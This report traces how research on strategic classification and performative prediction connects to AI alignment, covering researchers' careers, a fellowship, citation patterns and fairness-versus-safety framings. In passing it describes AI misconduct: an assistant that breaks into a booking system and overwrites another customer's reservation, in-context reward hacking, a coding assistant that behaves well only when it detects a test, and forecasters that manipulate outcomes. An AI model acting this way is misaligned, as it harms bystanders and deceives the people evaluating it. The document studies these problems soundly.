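By October 2024 she was giving examples of people who reward a system because they cannot see what it did. In one, a user asks an AI assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name, and the user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs up. She had once feared that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it lacked the information that anyone valued it. She now argued that language models have such information, but that developers have no reliable way to turn it into the system's goal.

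Smitha Milli is the clearest case of a researcher in both fields. Hardt and Dragan both advised Milli's PhD, according to Milli's biography on the Foresight Institute's page *Smitha Milli*. The papers on strategic classification never mentioned alignment, but Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (May 2019), which announced a grant to Milli and seven other students, connected the two. It describes Milli's research as aiming to make machine learning systems "more value-aligned" and gives two examples of how human behaviour makes this difficult. A system may have to learn what users want even though they act irrationally, or make the right decisions about people even though they adapt strategically.

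Milli finished the PhD in 2022 and became a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell Tech. Open Philanthropy paid for that post too, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Smitha Milli*. Milli later joined FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, and worked there on *pluralistic alignment*, which Yale FDS's page *Smitha Milli* describes as making systems inclusive of and effective for people with differing viewpoints. Hardt now lists Milli at Meta Superintelligence Labs.

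One example is *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, an essay by Milli and four others listed by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It adds a requirement from voting theory, *justified representation*, to the ranking of online comments. Suppose a site shows ten comments to its 1,000 readers. The requirement is that if any 100 readers all like the same comment, at least one of them must like one of the ten shown. A ranking based only on total votes could fill all ten places with the majority's favourites.

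The 2018 paper is about which groups a lender's rule burdens, and the later essay is about which groups a ranking leaves out. Milli therefore seems to have brought a question from fairness research into alignment, along with a distrust of clicks and other easily observed behaviour.

### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, ran the fellowship as part of its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. It looked for students interested in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. Asya Bergal advertised the fellowship on a mailing list for women in machine learning in October 2021. Bergal wrote in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) that fellows could receive up to five years of support, with a chance of renewal. Each year they got a $40,000 stipend, their tuition and fees, and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other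 research costs.

Open Philanthropy gave the students in the fellowship a "broad mandate" to decide what kinds of research would be most valuable, exchange ideas with like-minded students and professors, and act on their conclusions. In the first three announcements below, it also said it planned to bring fellows together once or twice a year.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Total grant | Fellows who studied incentives, performativity or changing populations |
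|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Over 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 | Smitha Milli, Lydia Liu, Max Simchowitz |
| 2020 | Over 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 | Frances Ding, Leqi Liu |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | $1,000,000 | Meena Jagadeesan |
| 2022 | Not stated | 11 | $1,840,000 | Johannes Treutlein |

(Open Philanthropy counted four fellows in 2021 but named five. The last column includes work that fellows did after they won the award.)

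Hardt was advising four of these 34 fellows, Milli, Lydia Liu, Ding and Jagadeesan, when they won their fellowships. Lydia Liu and Simchowitz had both worked on the 2018 paper about the delayed impact of lending rules, which won a best paper award. Treutlein worked on alignment before taking up performative prediction.

The selection is good evidence that Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about advanced AI, also saw value in research on incentives and social impact. It accepted that research as the students framed it. In 2019 it described Lydia Liu's aim as reliable algorithms with a positive long-term effect on society. In 2020 it described Ding as interested in algorithms that can handle "adaptive behavior in the real world". In 2021 it mentioned Jagadeesan's work on the incentives that decision-making systems create and on fairness in systems with several stages. None of these descriptions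 mentions AI systems that act against human intent.

It is much less certain that the fellowship changed what anyone studied, since the students might have done the same research without its funding. Milli had written about obedient robots two years before winning it. Hardt's list of former students shows Lydia Liu as an assistant professor at Princeton and Ding at Meta, but these jobs aren't evidence that either turned to safety.

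The fellowship also put these researchers in the same group as people who worked mainly on safety. Ding's class included Dan Hendrycks, who wanted to identify the components of safe AI. But both were at Berkeley and shared an adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, so they probably didn't need the fellowship to meet. The fellowship is more likely to have introduced Jagadeesan and Leqi Liu, who wrote the position paper *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* with Sarah Dean and Evan Dong. They were fellows from different classes and universities, and may have met at the fellowship's gatherings. But they also had similar interests and could have met at a conference.

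The Cooperative AI Foundation also supports PhD students who work on interactions between AI systems. One of its fellows, Niklas Lauffer, has worked with Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Lauffer says in the foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* that he first encountered multi-agent systems through research on the safety of autonomous systems. He did not come to the subject through strategic classification.

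### Jagadeesan and the feedback loop

Jagadeesan started her PhD at Berkeley with three advisers, Hardt, Steinhardt and Michael I. Jordan. Hardt then left for Tübingen, and by her third year her advisers were Jordan and Steinhardt (Underline, *Meena Jagadeesan*).

Her publications follow a similar course. Jagadeesan's website lists a 2021 paper with Mendler-Dünner and Hardt on alternatives to the standard assumptions about how people respond to a classifier. In 2022 she published two papers on performativity, including one with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner that defined performative power. She then wrote papers on recommender systems with Steinhardt, and in 2024 the two published *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* with Alexander Pan and Erik Jones.

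That title uses terms from both fields. The feedback loops in performative prediction usually run through retraining. In this paper, the loop can run while a language model is in use, because the model's earlier actions affect the text it reads next. For example, a system that writes social media posts and sees how readers reacted might make each new post more provocative than the last. Jagadeesan had the background to contribute the idea of a feedback loop, although a paper with four authors doesn't show who contributed what.

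She did not switch fields, however. On the same website she places her research between machine learning and economics and says she is particularly interested in competition among the companies, creators and users around an AI system. The paper on reward hacking is an exception among many about markets and platforms.

### From alignment to performative prediction

Treutlein and Hudson moved in the other direction. Treutlein was about to start a PhD at Berkeley when he won the fellowship in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) describes him as working on learned optimization, where a trained model itself searches for good solutions, and on goals that stay stable in new situations. The Future of Life Institute, which funds work on large-scale risks, paid half of his award.

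Later that year he and Hudson joined MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. They worked on their forum posts about honest oracles while they were there.

The alignment researchers learned of the research on performative prediction from a personal contact, Alexander Pan, who soon afterward wrote about reward hacking with Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, a contributor to that research. In their second post, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), they also thank Erik Jenner for discussions. Jenner and Treutlein had won the fellowship in the same class and were starting at Berkeley at the same time. The fellowship may have helped connect them, but Jenner came from alignment too.

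The posts led to a paper by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, and MATS names Treutlein and Hudson as its fellows on that paper. Four researchers wrote it, and it lists their affiliations as Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, the University of Toronto and the Center on Long-Term Risk. None of the four had written the founding papers on performative prediction, and Hardt's former students did not join the project.

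Florian Dorner may also have moved towards Hardt's field, though the evidence is weaker. The early publications he lists in *Sitemap* include a 2021 research agenda on forecasting AI progress, written with four co-authors, and a review of whether pricing algorithms could learn to collude. These subjects are closer to AI policy than to alignment. He has master's degrees in mathematics and in science, technology and policy.

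Dorner started his PhD with Hardt in October 2022. His project, which he describes in *Accountability for AI*, was about the harm AI systems might do to society, including accidents and political destabilization. He wanted to understand this harm better, find ways to monitor and demonstrate it, build tools developers could use to reduce it, and suggest how policymakers could align developers' incentives with society's interests.

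Dorner now says on his website that most of his work is about data quality, especially in benchmarking and evaluation. This later work includes his theorem on the limits of using one model to judge another. The theorem fits the monitoring part of the original project, since holding a developer to account requires reliably measuring what its system does. Dorner seems to have come to Tübingen with a question about accountability and found statistical methods for it there.

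### Into government and AI companies

Yonadav Shavit and Benjamin Edelman co-wrote *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020), which studies how a decision-maker can learn about causes when people change their features in response to a rule. Both earned computer science PhDs at Harvard and now work on the governance or security of advanced AI.

Before his doctorate, Shavit worked on AI policy and grantmaking at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Yonadav Shavit*. His interest in policy therefore did not come only from his work on strategic behaviour. In his undated MATS profile, *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)*, he says he has been at OpenAI for two years, first as a technical policy researcher and then working on national security policy. He helped write the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

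Shavit's doctoral thesis was about ways to verify claims about the training of large AI models when those claims bear on national security. This resembles strategic classification in one respect, because whoever checks a claim has to expect that the other side may have reason to mislead. But he does not make the comparison in his profile, and verifying how someone trained a model requires very different tools from setting a cutoff for loans.

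*Benjamin Edelman (Fed)* (2024, updated December 2025), a staff page from the US government's standards agency, NIST, lists Edelman as Agent Security Lead at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His team tracks how vulnerable AI systems are to attack, according to TechCongress' *Ben Edelman*, which also mentions his earlier research on machine learning and strategic incentives.

An attacker who plants misleading instructions for an AI agent resembles an applicant who games a classifier, because both choose an input to get the output they want. Edelman's old subject is therefore useful preparation for his new one, though this isn't evidence that he uses the same methods. He now works for CAISI, a government body that studies OpenAI's products, and his former co-author Shavit has led OpenAI's dealings with it.

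Other students from the original Berkeley group went to AI companies. Hardt lists nine former PhD students, four of whom are at Meta, Anthropic or OpenAI. John Miller, who co-wrote the papers on social burden and on causal modelling, finished in 2022 and is at Anthropic. Yu Sun, who finished in 2023, is at OpenAI and will become a professor at the University of Washington. Chloe Hsu was at Safe Superintelligence before she joined Isomorphic Labs. These moves show only that AI companies hired people with this training, since employees of a company concerned with safety don't necessarily work on it.

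Perdomo and Zrnic, who founded performative prediction with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, stayed in academia. Perdomo is now at New York University and Zrnic at Stanford.

Researchers can also take up a safety question without changing fields. Benjamin Laufer led the paper on weak safety regulation while he was a doctoral student at Cornell Tech. On his website, he names Jon Kleinberg and the technology ethicist Helen Nissenbaum as his advisers, and says that he studies how AI technologies interact with people and institutions and how they should be governed. That description covers AI safety regulation, so he could apply the game theory he already used to a new kind of company.

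Maksym Andriushchenko leads the nearest safety group in Tübingen, the AI Safety and Alignment group at Hardt's institute, according to the Foresight Institute's *Maksym Andriushchenko*. His background differs from that of the performative prediction researchers. He won the Open Phil fellowship in 2022 for work on making models robust to attack, and finished his PhD at EPFL in 2024. He had worked at the University of Tübingen before his doctorate, so he had ties to the city unconnected to Hardt's students or performative prediction.

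### Workshops with both subjects on the programme

Workshops are weaker evidence of contact between fields than shared advisers or co-written papers. A researcher can present a paper at a workshop without talking to anyone from another field, and a workshop's title may be broader than its programme.

Jagadeesan presented her paper with Mendler-Dünner and Hardt at the NeurIPS 2021 workshop Learning in Presence of Strategic Behavior. The workshop was about strategic learning itself, so her presenting there does not indicate any contact with alignment researchers. By 2024 such events also covered language models. Jagadeesan's publication list for that year includes a paper on Stackelberg games for a workshop on foundation models and game theory, held at a conference on economics and computation. The new subject brought the field closer to the systems that alignment researchers study, though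 still through the field's own meetings.

Dragan gave her talks to an audience interested in alignment, and she appeared there only as an alignment researcher, although she had also worked on strategic classification. She could have drawn on that work in her December 2023 talk, which was about human models, but she used examples from robotics and language models.

The ICLR 2025 Workshop on Human-AI Coevolution, whose title could interest both fields, accepted *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2025). The paper is about forecasting what a group will do when each member's best choice depends on what the others choose. Most earlier work on performative prediction left out this dependence.

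Suppose a village needs five of its ten households to help build a flood wall. A forecaster announces that nobody will help. If the households believe this, none has a reason to help, because one household can't build the wall alone. The forecast comes true and the village floods.

In the paper's simulation of such a dilemma, people decide whether to trust the forecaster based on its past accuracy. Searching for stable, accurate forecasts can then lead, with high probability, to the lowest possible welfare for the group. A forecaster that knows how people update their beliefs can find a better balance between accuracy and welfare.

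Treutlein and Hudson had faced the same problem with bank runs, where an honest forecast could still ruin the bank. But they wanted to stop the predictor from choosing among outcomes, whereas the workshop paper uses knowledge of people's reactions to improve the outcome. Its abstract presents this as a problem of social welfare and mechanism design and doesn't mention alignment or oracle AI.

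## Which papers cite which

A citation is modest evidence of contact between fields. Unlike a shared employer or workshop, it shows that a researcher knew of a paper and thought it worth mentioning. But researchers cite for many reasons, so the table below separates three: using a result or idea from the other field, borrowing a term, and only acknowledging that related work exists.

The table has eleven entries, chosen because their subjects are close to both fields. They include early papers on strategic classification, a paper on recommender systems, surveys of performative prediction, and alignment papers about predictions or reward hacking. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), the latest of the surveys and not mentioned earlier in this report, reviewed 84 works on performative prediction. The sample is small and far from random, so it can show what kinds of contact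 exist between the fields but not how common they are. It also contains no broad survey of alignment, and cannot show whether most alignment researchers have heard of performative prediction. Where a document cites several works from the other field, the table lists only the most relevant.

| Document | Year | Side | Cites from the other side | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Classification* | 2016 | Strategic | None | |
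| *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* | 2018 | Strategic | None | |
| *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* | 2019 | Strategic | Everitt and others (2019) | Acknowledges |
| *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* | 2022 | Performative | Carroll and others (2021) | Uses an idea |
| *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, first version | 2023 | Performative | None | |
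| The same survey, second version | 2025 | Performative | Pan and others (2024) | Borrows a term |
| *When Predictions Shape Reality* | 2025 | Performative | *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) | Uses a result |
| First forum post on honest oracles | 2022 | Alignment | None | |
| *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* | 2023 | Alignment | Earlier work on performative prediction | Borrows terms, acknowledges results |
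| *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* | 2023 | Alignment | Perdomo and colleagues (2020) | Borrows terms, compares results |
| *BAITBENCH* | 2026 | Alignment | Hardt (2026) | Acknowledges |

Two of the four blanks mean little. When Hardt and colleagues circulated *Strategic Classification* in 2015, there was hardly any technical alignment research to cite. Treutlein and Hudson wrote their first post before they knew of performative prediction. The blank for the 2018 paper is more significant, because Milli and Dragan had already published on alignment.

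The papers also vary a lot in how much they depend on the work they cite. Dean and Morgenstern took the goal of leaving people's preferences alone partly from Carroll and colleagues, then proved their own theorems about it. Oesterheld and colleagues adopted the terms "stable" and "optimal", and had to compare their results with similar ones already in the literature. Miller and colleagues cite Everitt only to distinguish a related question from their own, and could have removed the reference without changing any argument. *BAITBENCH* cites Hardt for an account of contaminated benchmarks, a topic unrelated to performative prediction.

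### One survey, two versions

The survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner allows a closer comparison because its two versions date from October 2023 and May 2025, before and after the paper by Pan and others.

Both versions of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey have a section on how predictions affect people, titled "Algorithmic fairness and interventions" in the 2023 text. Its main example is the 2018 paper on the delayed impact of lending rules, and it also covers studies of labour markets, predictive policing and models that amplify bias in their own training data. The section does not mention reward hacking, and the survey's reference list contains no alignment research.

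The 2025 text retitles the section "Model evaluation, algorithmic fairness and reward hacking" and keeps most of the old content, adding two examples. One is Kirsten Martin's work on "predatory predictions", where business incentives combine with performativity to favour false positives. The other, a single sentence, cites Pan and others for illustrating how performativity can encourage reward hacking in generative models, causing harm to others that accuracy tests do not detect.

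That sentence is all the survey has on reward hacking. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner don't define it or discuss how to prevent it, so the section covers less than the title suggests. But their argument does include it as another harm that appears only after a firm deploys a model and that won't show up in an accuracy score.

The second version adds more than 25 references, and Pan and others is the only alignment paper among them. Jagadeesan is one of its four authors, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner thank her in both versions as a co-author of the work they are surveying, so they could have learned of the paper from her without following alignment research. Most of the other additions concern performative prediction itself, including its extension to reinforcement learning and to generative models trained on their own output.

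### The pointer to safe reinforcement learning

Both versions also cite a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning by García and Fernández, so this citation predates any interest in reward hacking. It appears at the end of a discussion of how a firm can search for the performatively optimal model without deploying every candidate.

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner had shown in 2022 how a firm can get by with fewer trials. After deploying a model θ, the firm sees all the resulting data, and can calculate how any other model θ′ would have done on them. What it doesn't know is how far the data would move if it deployed θ′ instead. If the data move by at most ε per unit change in the model, and the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the data, then

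|PR(θ′) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))| ≤ Lε‖θ′ − θ‖.

Suppose the crowdfunding site has only announced 0.6, which gave a loss of 0.24, and knows that ε is 0.5. L equals 1 for both extreme announcements, 0 and 1.

- On current data, announcing 0 would give a loss of 0.60. The reaction of backers could change this by at most 0.30, so the loss would be at least 0.30. The site can rule out this announcement without trying it on anybody.
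- Announcing 1 would give a loss of 0.40 on current data, and somewhere between 0.20 and 0.60 once backers had reacted. That might beat 0.24, so the site has to try it or do without.

The method keeps the site from wasting trials on inaccurate models, but it doesn't protect the backers, who might lose money if the site publishes an inflated forecast as an experiment. Safe reinforcement learning is relevant because it studies how a system can learn by trial and error without doing serious damage.

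Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite García and Fernández in both 2023 and 2025 when they suggest methods for exploring under constraints, but their reason for suggesting them changed. In 2023 they presented these methods only as an interesting way to extend the search for low-risk models. In 2025 they said the methods could take account of the consequences of deployment and "safeguard against negative impact". The citation is at best a weak link to alignment, because a system can explore cautiously and still pursue an objective its designers would reject.

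### A missing reference that would have helped

Neither version of the survey cites the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, which has "performative predictions" in its title. This is surprising because the survey opens with almost the same problem that the paper studies.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner start from two 1954 papers, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. All three researchers asked whether a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone announces the forecast ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R has no jumps, its graph must meet the diagonal line where the outcome equals the forecast. For the crowdfunding site, the graph meets the line at the stable forecast of 0.6.

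An accurate public forecast exists, and in the 1954 setting a forecaster scored on accuracy would choose it, because the announcement fully determines the outcome and a forecast that comes true has no error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that this no longer holds in machine learning, where nobody can assume perfect prediction. For example, a model may be too limited to represent the right answer.

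The oracle papers isolate chance as another cause. Nothing limits the crowdfunding site's model, yet the site still gains by inflating its forecast, because this makes the outcome less uncertain. The survey shows that stable and optimal models differ, but it doesn't include the oracle papers' finding that even an unlimited forecaster has a reason to misreport.

### Two recent surveys

Fybish and Susnjak, at Massey University in New Zealand, have no evident connection to the Berkeley researchers. They found the works they reviewed by searching three databases in May 2025 and removing duplicates and irrelevant papers from the 724 results.

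Fybish and Susnjak list "AI Governance & Safety" among their keywords, but mostly mean the safety of ordinary predictive models. Their two main examples come from hospitals. One model predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can prevent it. The other predicts which patients will die, and may lead doctors to withdraw treatment from someone who would have lived. The risks they list include misleading accuracy figures, models that oscillate between answers, bias against minorities, harmful self-fulfilling prophecies and loss of public trust. They don't list the risk of a capable predictor that steers events to improve its own score. They also offer a grid for deciding how much oversight a model needs, based on how strongly its predictions change the world and how much the change matters.

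They do cite *Joint Scoring Rules*, which was written to address that risk. They cite it when discussing several models that affect the same population, such as the admissions models of competing universities. They describe dishonest reporting as a challenge unique to competitive settings, and zero-sum scoring as a possible solution.

The survey describes Hudson's solution correctly but reverses the problem. Hudson proposed competition as a way to stop a *single* adviser from misreporting. A reader of the survey could easily conclude that a single adviser doesn't have this problem, when the opposite is closer to the truth. The citation is evidence that an alignment result has reached the literature on performative prediction, but without the reason for it.

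The survey also uses the word "alignment", in the phrase "causal alignment". The phrase comes from research on clinical prediction and means designing and testing a model for its effect on patients' health, not just its accuracy. The idea resembles AI alignment, but the shared word isn't evidence of borrowing.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the 2026 survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues, discusses Goodhart's law, which alignment researchers often use to explain reward hacking. This overlap isn't enough to show that the survey drew on alignment research, since both fields could have taken the law from the economist who introduced it when writing about monetary policy.

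### Why there are so few citations

One possible explanation is that alignment researchers often publish on forums, where academics don't look. For example, Fybish and Susnjak accepted preprints and theses but excluded "non-scholarly works", which would normally rule out the posts by Treutlein and Hudson, though they did include Hudson's later academic paper on related ideas. But forum publishing can't explain why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey left out Oesterheld and colleagues, who had turned the posts into an academic paper two years before the survey's second version.

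Differences in conference explain even less. Pan and others presented their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where Perdomo and colleagues had introduced performative prediction in 2020, which fits the idea that researchers cite what they come across at their own meetings. But the survey doesn't mention the work on changeable reward functions that Carroll, Foote and colleagues presented there in the same year as Pan and others, although that work is about systems that change the people who judge them.

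The fields also use different examples, and a researcher looking for work on loans or search results may not recognise a paper about oracles as relevant. The second version of the survey mildly supports this, since its one alignment citation concerns generative models and was added with other new material on generative models. But the survey's opening discussion of election forecasts closely resembles the alignment researchers' example of a newspaper that predicts a bank run, so similar examples were evidently not enough to prompt a citation.

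Personal contact could explain more of the citations. Milli worked on both subjects before co-writing the paper that cites Everitt, and Jagadeesan links the survey to Pan and others. Pan told Treutlein and Hudson about performative prediction. Dean had been at Berkeley, like Carroll and his co-authors. This pattern is suggestive, but Berkeley researchers wrote so much of both literatures that many citations would connect two of them even without personal contact.

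Fybish and Susnjak are an exception. A shared term may have led them to Hudson's paper, as a colleague led others to alignment work. They searched for the phrase "performative prediction", and the paper's full title ends with "Zero-Sum Competition Avoids Performative Prediction". Their search would probably have missed an alignment paper that described the same problem only in terms of oracles and manipulation.

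## How fairness-oriented and safety-oriented researchers describe the same problem

Researchers in performative prediction and alignment rarely cite each other, and a similar gap separates the much larger fairness-oriented and safety-oriented communities. Fairness-oriented researchers study harm to people and groups from systems in use, while safety-oriented researchers study harm from capable AI systems that act against human intent. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counts how often researchers from the two communities, which it calls AI ethics and AI safety, write papers together.

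### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those that weren't mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Fewer than one paper in ten matched keywords from both lists.

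Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. About half would have done so if these authors had chosen co-authors regardless of field. Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random.

The divide is probably less sharp than the main figure of 83.1% suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed inside their own community. These numbers are consistent with 83.1% only if authors who matched both lists have no category of their own, so the calculation seems to leave out the people most likely to work across the divide. Two ethics researchers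 are also less likely to be connected within five steps (15.0%) than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher, so some of the distance comes from ethics research being scattered.

The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities, and the abstract emphasises that cooperation depends on a few people. But most academic networks have a few members with many connections, and the figure is still 52.9% when the community labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration is not specific to ties between these communities.

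The study is only indirect evidence about strategic classification and performative prediction. It leaves out the Alignment Forum, conferences on economics and computation, and everything before 2020. Its safety keywords include general terms such as "validation", so an ordinary fairness paper can count as mixed. But it shows that specialists in the two communities seldom work together, which makes it easier to keep describing similar problems in different ways.

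### Is the strategist a person or an AI system?

In strategic classification, it is a person who works out how to score well. In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) complain that the standard model "grimly" treats people as always gaming the system. They argue that people's behaviour depends on what they know, what they want and how they use their knowledge to get it. For example, a nurse may rewrite her CV because the screening software rejects people who describe the right experience in the wrong words. Calling this gaming assumes that the software was right about her before she rewrote it.

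Assuming the worst about how people will behave can also hurt them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe their 2021 result with Jagadeesan about the standard assumption that everyone responds to a rule with perfect rationality. Within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, this one leads to the optimal rule with the highest social burden. The assumption is also fragile, because stable rules can cease to exist if even a small fraction of people do not respond strategically.

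For safety-oriented researchers, the strategist is an AI system in training or under test, such as the coding assistant that writes secure code only when it recognises a test. The assistant has no obvious claim comparable to the nurse's claim to a fair hearing, and everyone who relies on the test is worse off if the assistant passes this way.

Researchers can consistently recommend leniency towards loan applicants and suspicion towards AI systems, because mistaken distrust has different consequences in each case. A lender who wrongly distrusts honest people burdens them with proving themselves. A developer who wrongly distrusts an honest system mostly loses time and money, although customers may have to wait for something useful. The similar mathematics of the two problems is no reason to treat a loan applicant like a possibly deceptive AI system.

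### Is the danger the firm or the AI system?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a forecast changes events only if it has authority and reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner take up this idea when they use the strength of performativity to measure a firm's power.

If the crowdfunding site from the first section charges a fee on every successful campaign, its owners have an obvious reason to announce a forecast of 1 instead of the honest 0.6. Safety-oriented researchers worry about a different case, in which the owners want honest forecasts but have accidentally trained a system that announces 1. Backers see the same inflated number in both cases, and the site has the same performative power. The cases differ in whether the owners would stop the inflated forecasts if they found out.

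The best argument for focusing on the firm is that a system can work exactly as the firm intends and still do harm. When a lender raises its cutoff to 700, its classifier does what the lender intends but harms creditworthy applicants. Making the classifier match the lender's intentions more closely would not help them. Roytburg and Miller draw the same contrast more generally, writing that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions and inequalities that the system reproduces.

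Safety-oriented researchers can reply that holding a firm responsible only works if the firm can control its system. If a capable system pursues something that neither its owners nor the public want, and nobody knows how to correct it, a fine will not solve the problem, and splitting the firm in two might leave both new firms with the same problem.

The two dangers can also combine. An oracle can steer people only if they pay attention to it, so limiting a platform's reach would also limit the damage a dishonest oracle could do there. This protection is weaker against an AI system that can act on computers directly, because it can cause harm without anyone paying attention to it.

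### Measured harm or arguments about the future?

Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley professor who wrote a machine learning textbook with Hardt, thinks safety developers have been looking at the wrong harms. In *The Banal Evil of AI Safety* (2025), which the weblog jmason.ie quotes, he mocks their talk of an AI system that kills people to make paperclips. He calls their "general blindness" to what harm might mean "unforgivable". Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint, the *distraction argument*, that focusing on improbable catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention from people AI systems are already hurting.

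Recht also works on ways to find such harm. He wrote a 2025 paper with Jessica Dai, Paula Gradu and Inioluwa Deborah Raji on identifying systemic harm from individual reports (ML Anthology, *Dai, Jessica*). For example, if one borrower in ten lives in a certain district but three complaints in ten come from there, the difference is worth investigating, even if no single complaint proves anything.

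Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* with Solon Barocas and Hardt, gives a different reason for watching systems in use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four steps that people often conflate: inventing a method, turning it into a product, deciding to adopt the product, and the spread of its use through society. They argue that this last step is slow wherever safety is critical. According to 4o4-ai's summary of their later guide to the essay, their central claim is that AI's risks arise when people deploy a system, not when they develop it, which gives individuals, organisations and policymakers several chances to intervene.

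In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are moving their focus from the near-term effects of AI to the medium term. They share this time horizon with many safety researchers, but disagree with their view that AI will be unlike earlier technologies.

People usually defend treating arguments as evidence on the grounds that some harms are irreversible, so a company that waits for them to occur before changing course will be too late. But a bad argument can survive for years if nobody tests it. Some people on the safety side have worried about this too. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel supports the growth of the field but says the arguments would need much better analysis before he would urge people to leave other good work for it.

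The contrast is much less clear in technical work. The study of social burden had to assume how hard it is for a borrower to raise a credit score, while alignment researchers helped run the Twitter audit, which surveyed real users. Researchers on both sides use models to fill gaps in the data. They disagree more about which gaps matter, such as what a poor applicant can afford or what a capable system would do if it inferred that it was not being monitored.

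### Law and collective action, or training and tests?

If the problem is a powerful firm, the natural remedies come from outside it and don't depend on its willingness to change. A competition authority can order a search engine to change its rankings, a rejected applicant can challenge the decision, and freelancers can coordinate the data they supply.

Changes to training require a developer who wants an honest system, unless a law compels the changes. A stop-gradient would lead the crowdfunding site's forecaster to the honest answer, but owners who care only about their score have no reason to use one. Safety-oriented researchers have often written for developers who already want an honest system but don't know how to build it.

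That lack of knowledge is also the best reason to work on training and evaluation. A court can order the site to publish honest forecasts, but someone has to know how to train a forecaster that gives them. People also can't contest a decision unless they notice that something is wrong, and a backer who sees an inflated forecast followed by a successful campaign has no obvious reason to complain.

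Roytburg and Miller describe the *scoping argument*, a complaint from engineers that recommendations from AI ethics are often too vague to build into a system. This complaint is somewhat persuasive against a demand for "justice" alone, but much less so against strategic classification. Social burden has a formula, so a lender that knows its applicants' costs can calculate it, and a regulator could set a limit on it.

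The remedies sometimes conflict, as when a defence against poisoned training data also blocks collective action by gig workers. But Roytburg and Miller suggest several ways to combine the two fields' methods. Auditors looking for discrimination could use safety researchers' tools for examining a model's internal workings. Developers who want human values to guide the supervision of AI systems could borrow ethics researchers' methods for involving affected people in design. A shared benchmark could require a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating groups fairly.

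### Two other meanings of "alignment"

Researchers in strategic learning also use the word "alignment" in senses other than AI alignment. Levanon and Rosenfeld study **incentive alignment**, where a system's users want its predictions to be correct, just as its owners do. For example, someone looking for a film wants suggestions that suit them, and may edit their profile to get them. A loan applicant's incentives are not aligned in this way, because the applicant wants to be approved whether or not they deserve it.

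In the formal definition, h is a classifier from some permitted set, x is a user's original features, y is the correct label, and Δ_h(x; z) is the features that the user presents in response to h, given private information z. The task is incentive-aligned if there is a classifier h such that, for every permitted classifier h′,

Pr[h(Δ_h(x; z)) ≠ y] ≤ Pr[h′(x) ≠ y].

In an incentive-aligned task, the best classifier makes no more mistakes when users change their features than the best classifier would if they didn't. Suppose a film site's best classifier is wrong 20% of the time using people's original profiles. People know their own taste correctly 90% of the time, and they edit their profiles to get the prediction they believe is right. If editing is easy enough for everyone, the error rate falls to 10%, so the task is incentive-aligned. Levanon and Rosenfeld point out that such a site should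 explain its model clearly, because this helps users make useful changes.

They describe incentive alignment as a situation in which strategic behaviour benefits both sides, but the formula measures only prediction errors. The school that counts books therefore satisfies the formula, because its best threshold produces no errors, even though some qualified families must buy books they don't want.

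The definition also takes the correct label as given. Levanon and Rosenfeld list recommender systems among the applications where incentives align, but Carroll and colleagues worry about recommenders that change what people like, which would change the correct label. A recommender could meet the definition for a person's current tastes while also changing those tastes, as alignment researchers fear.

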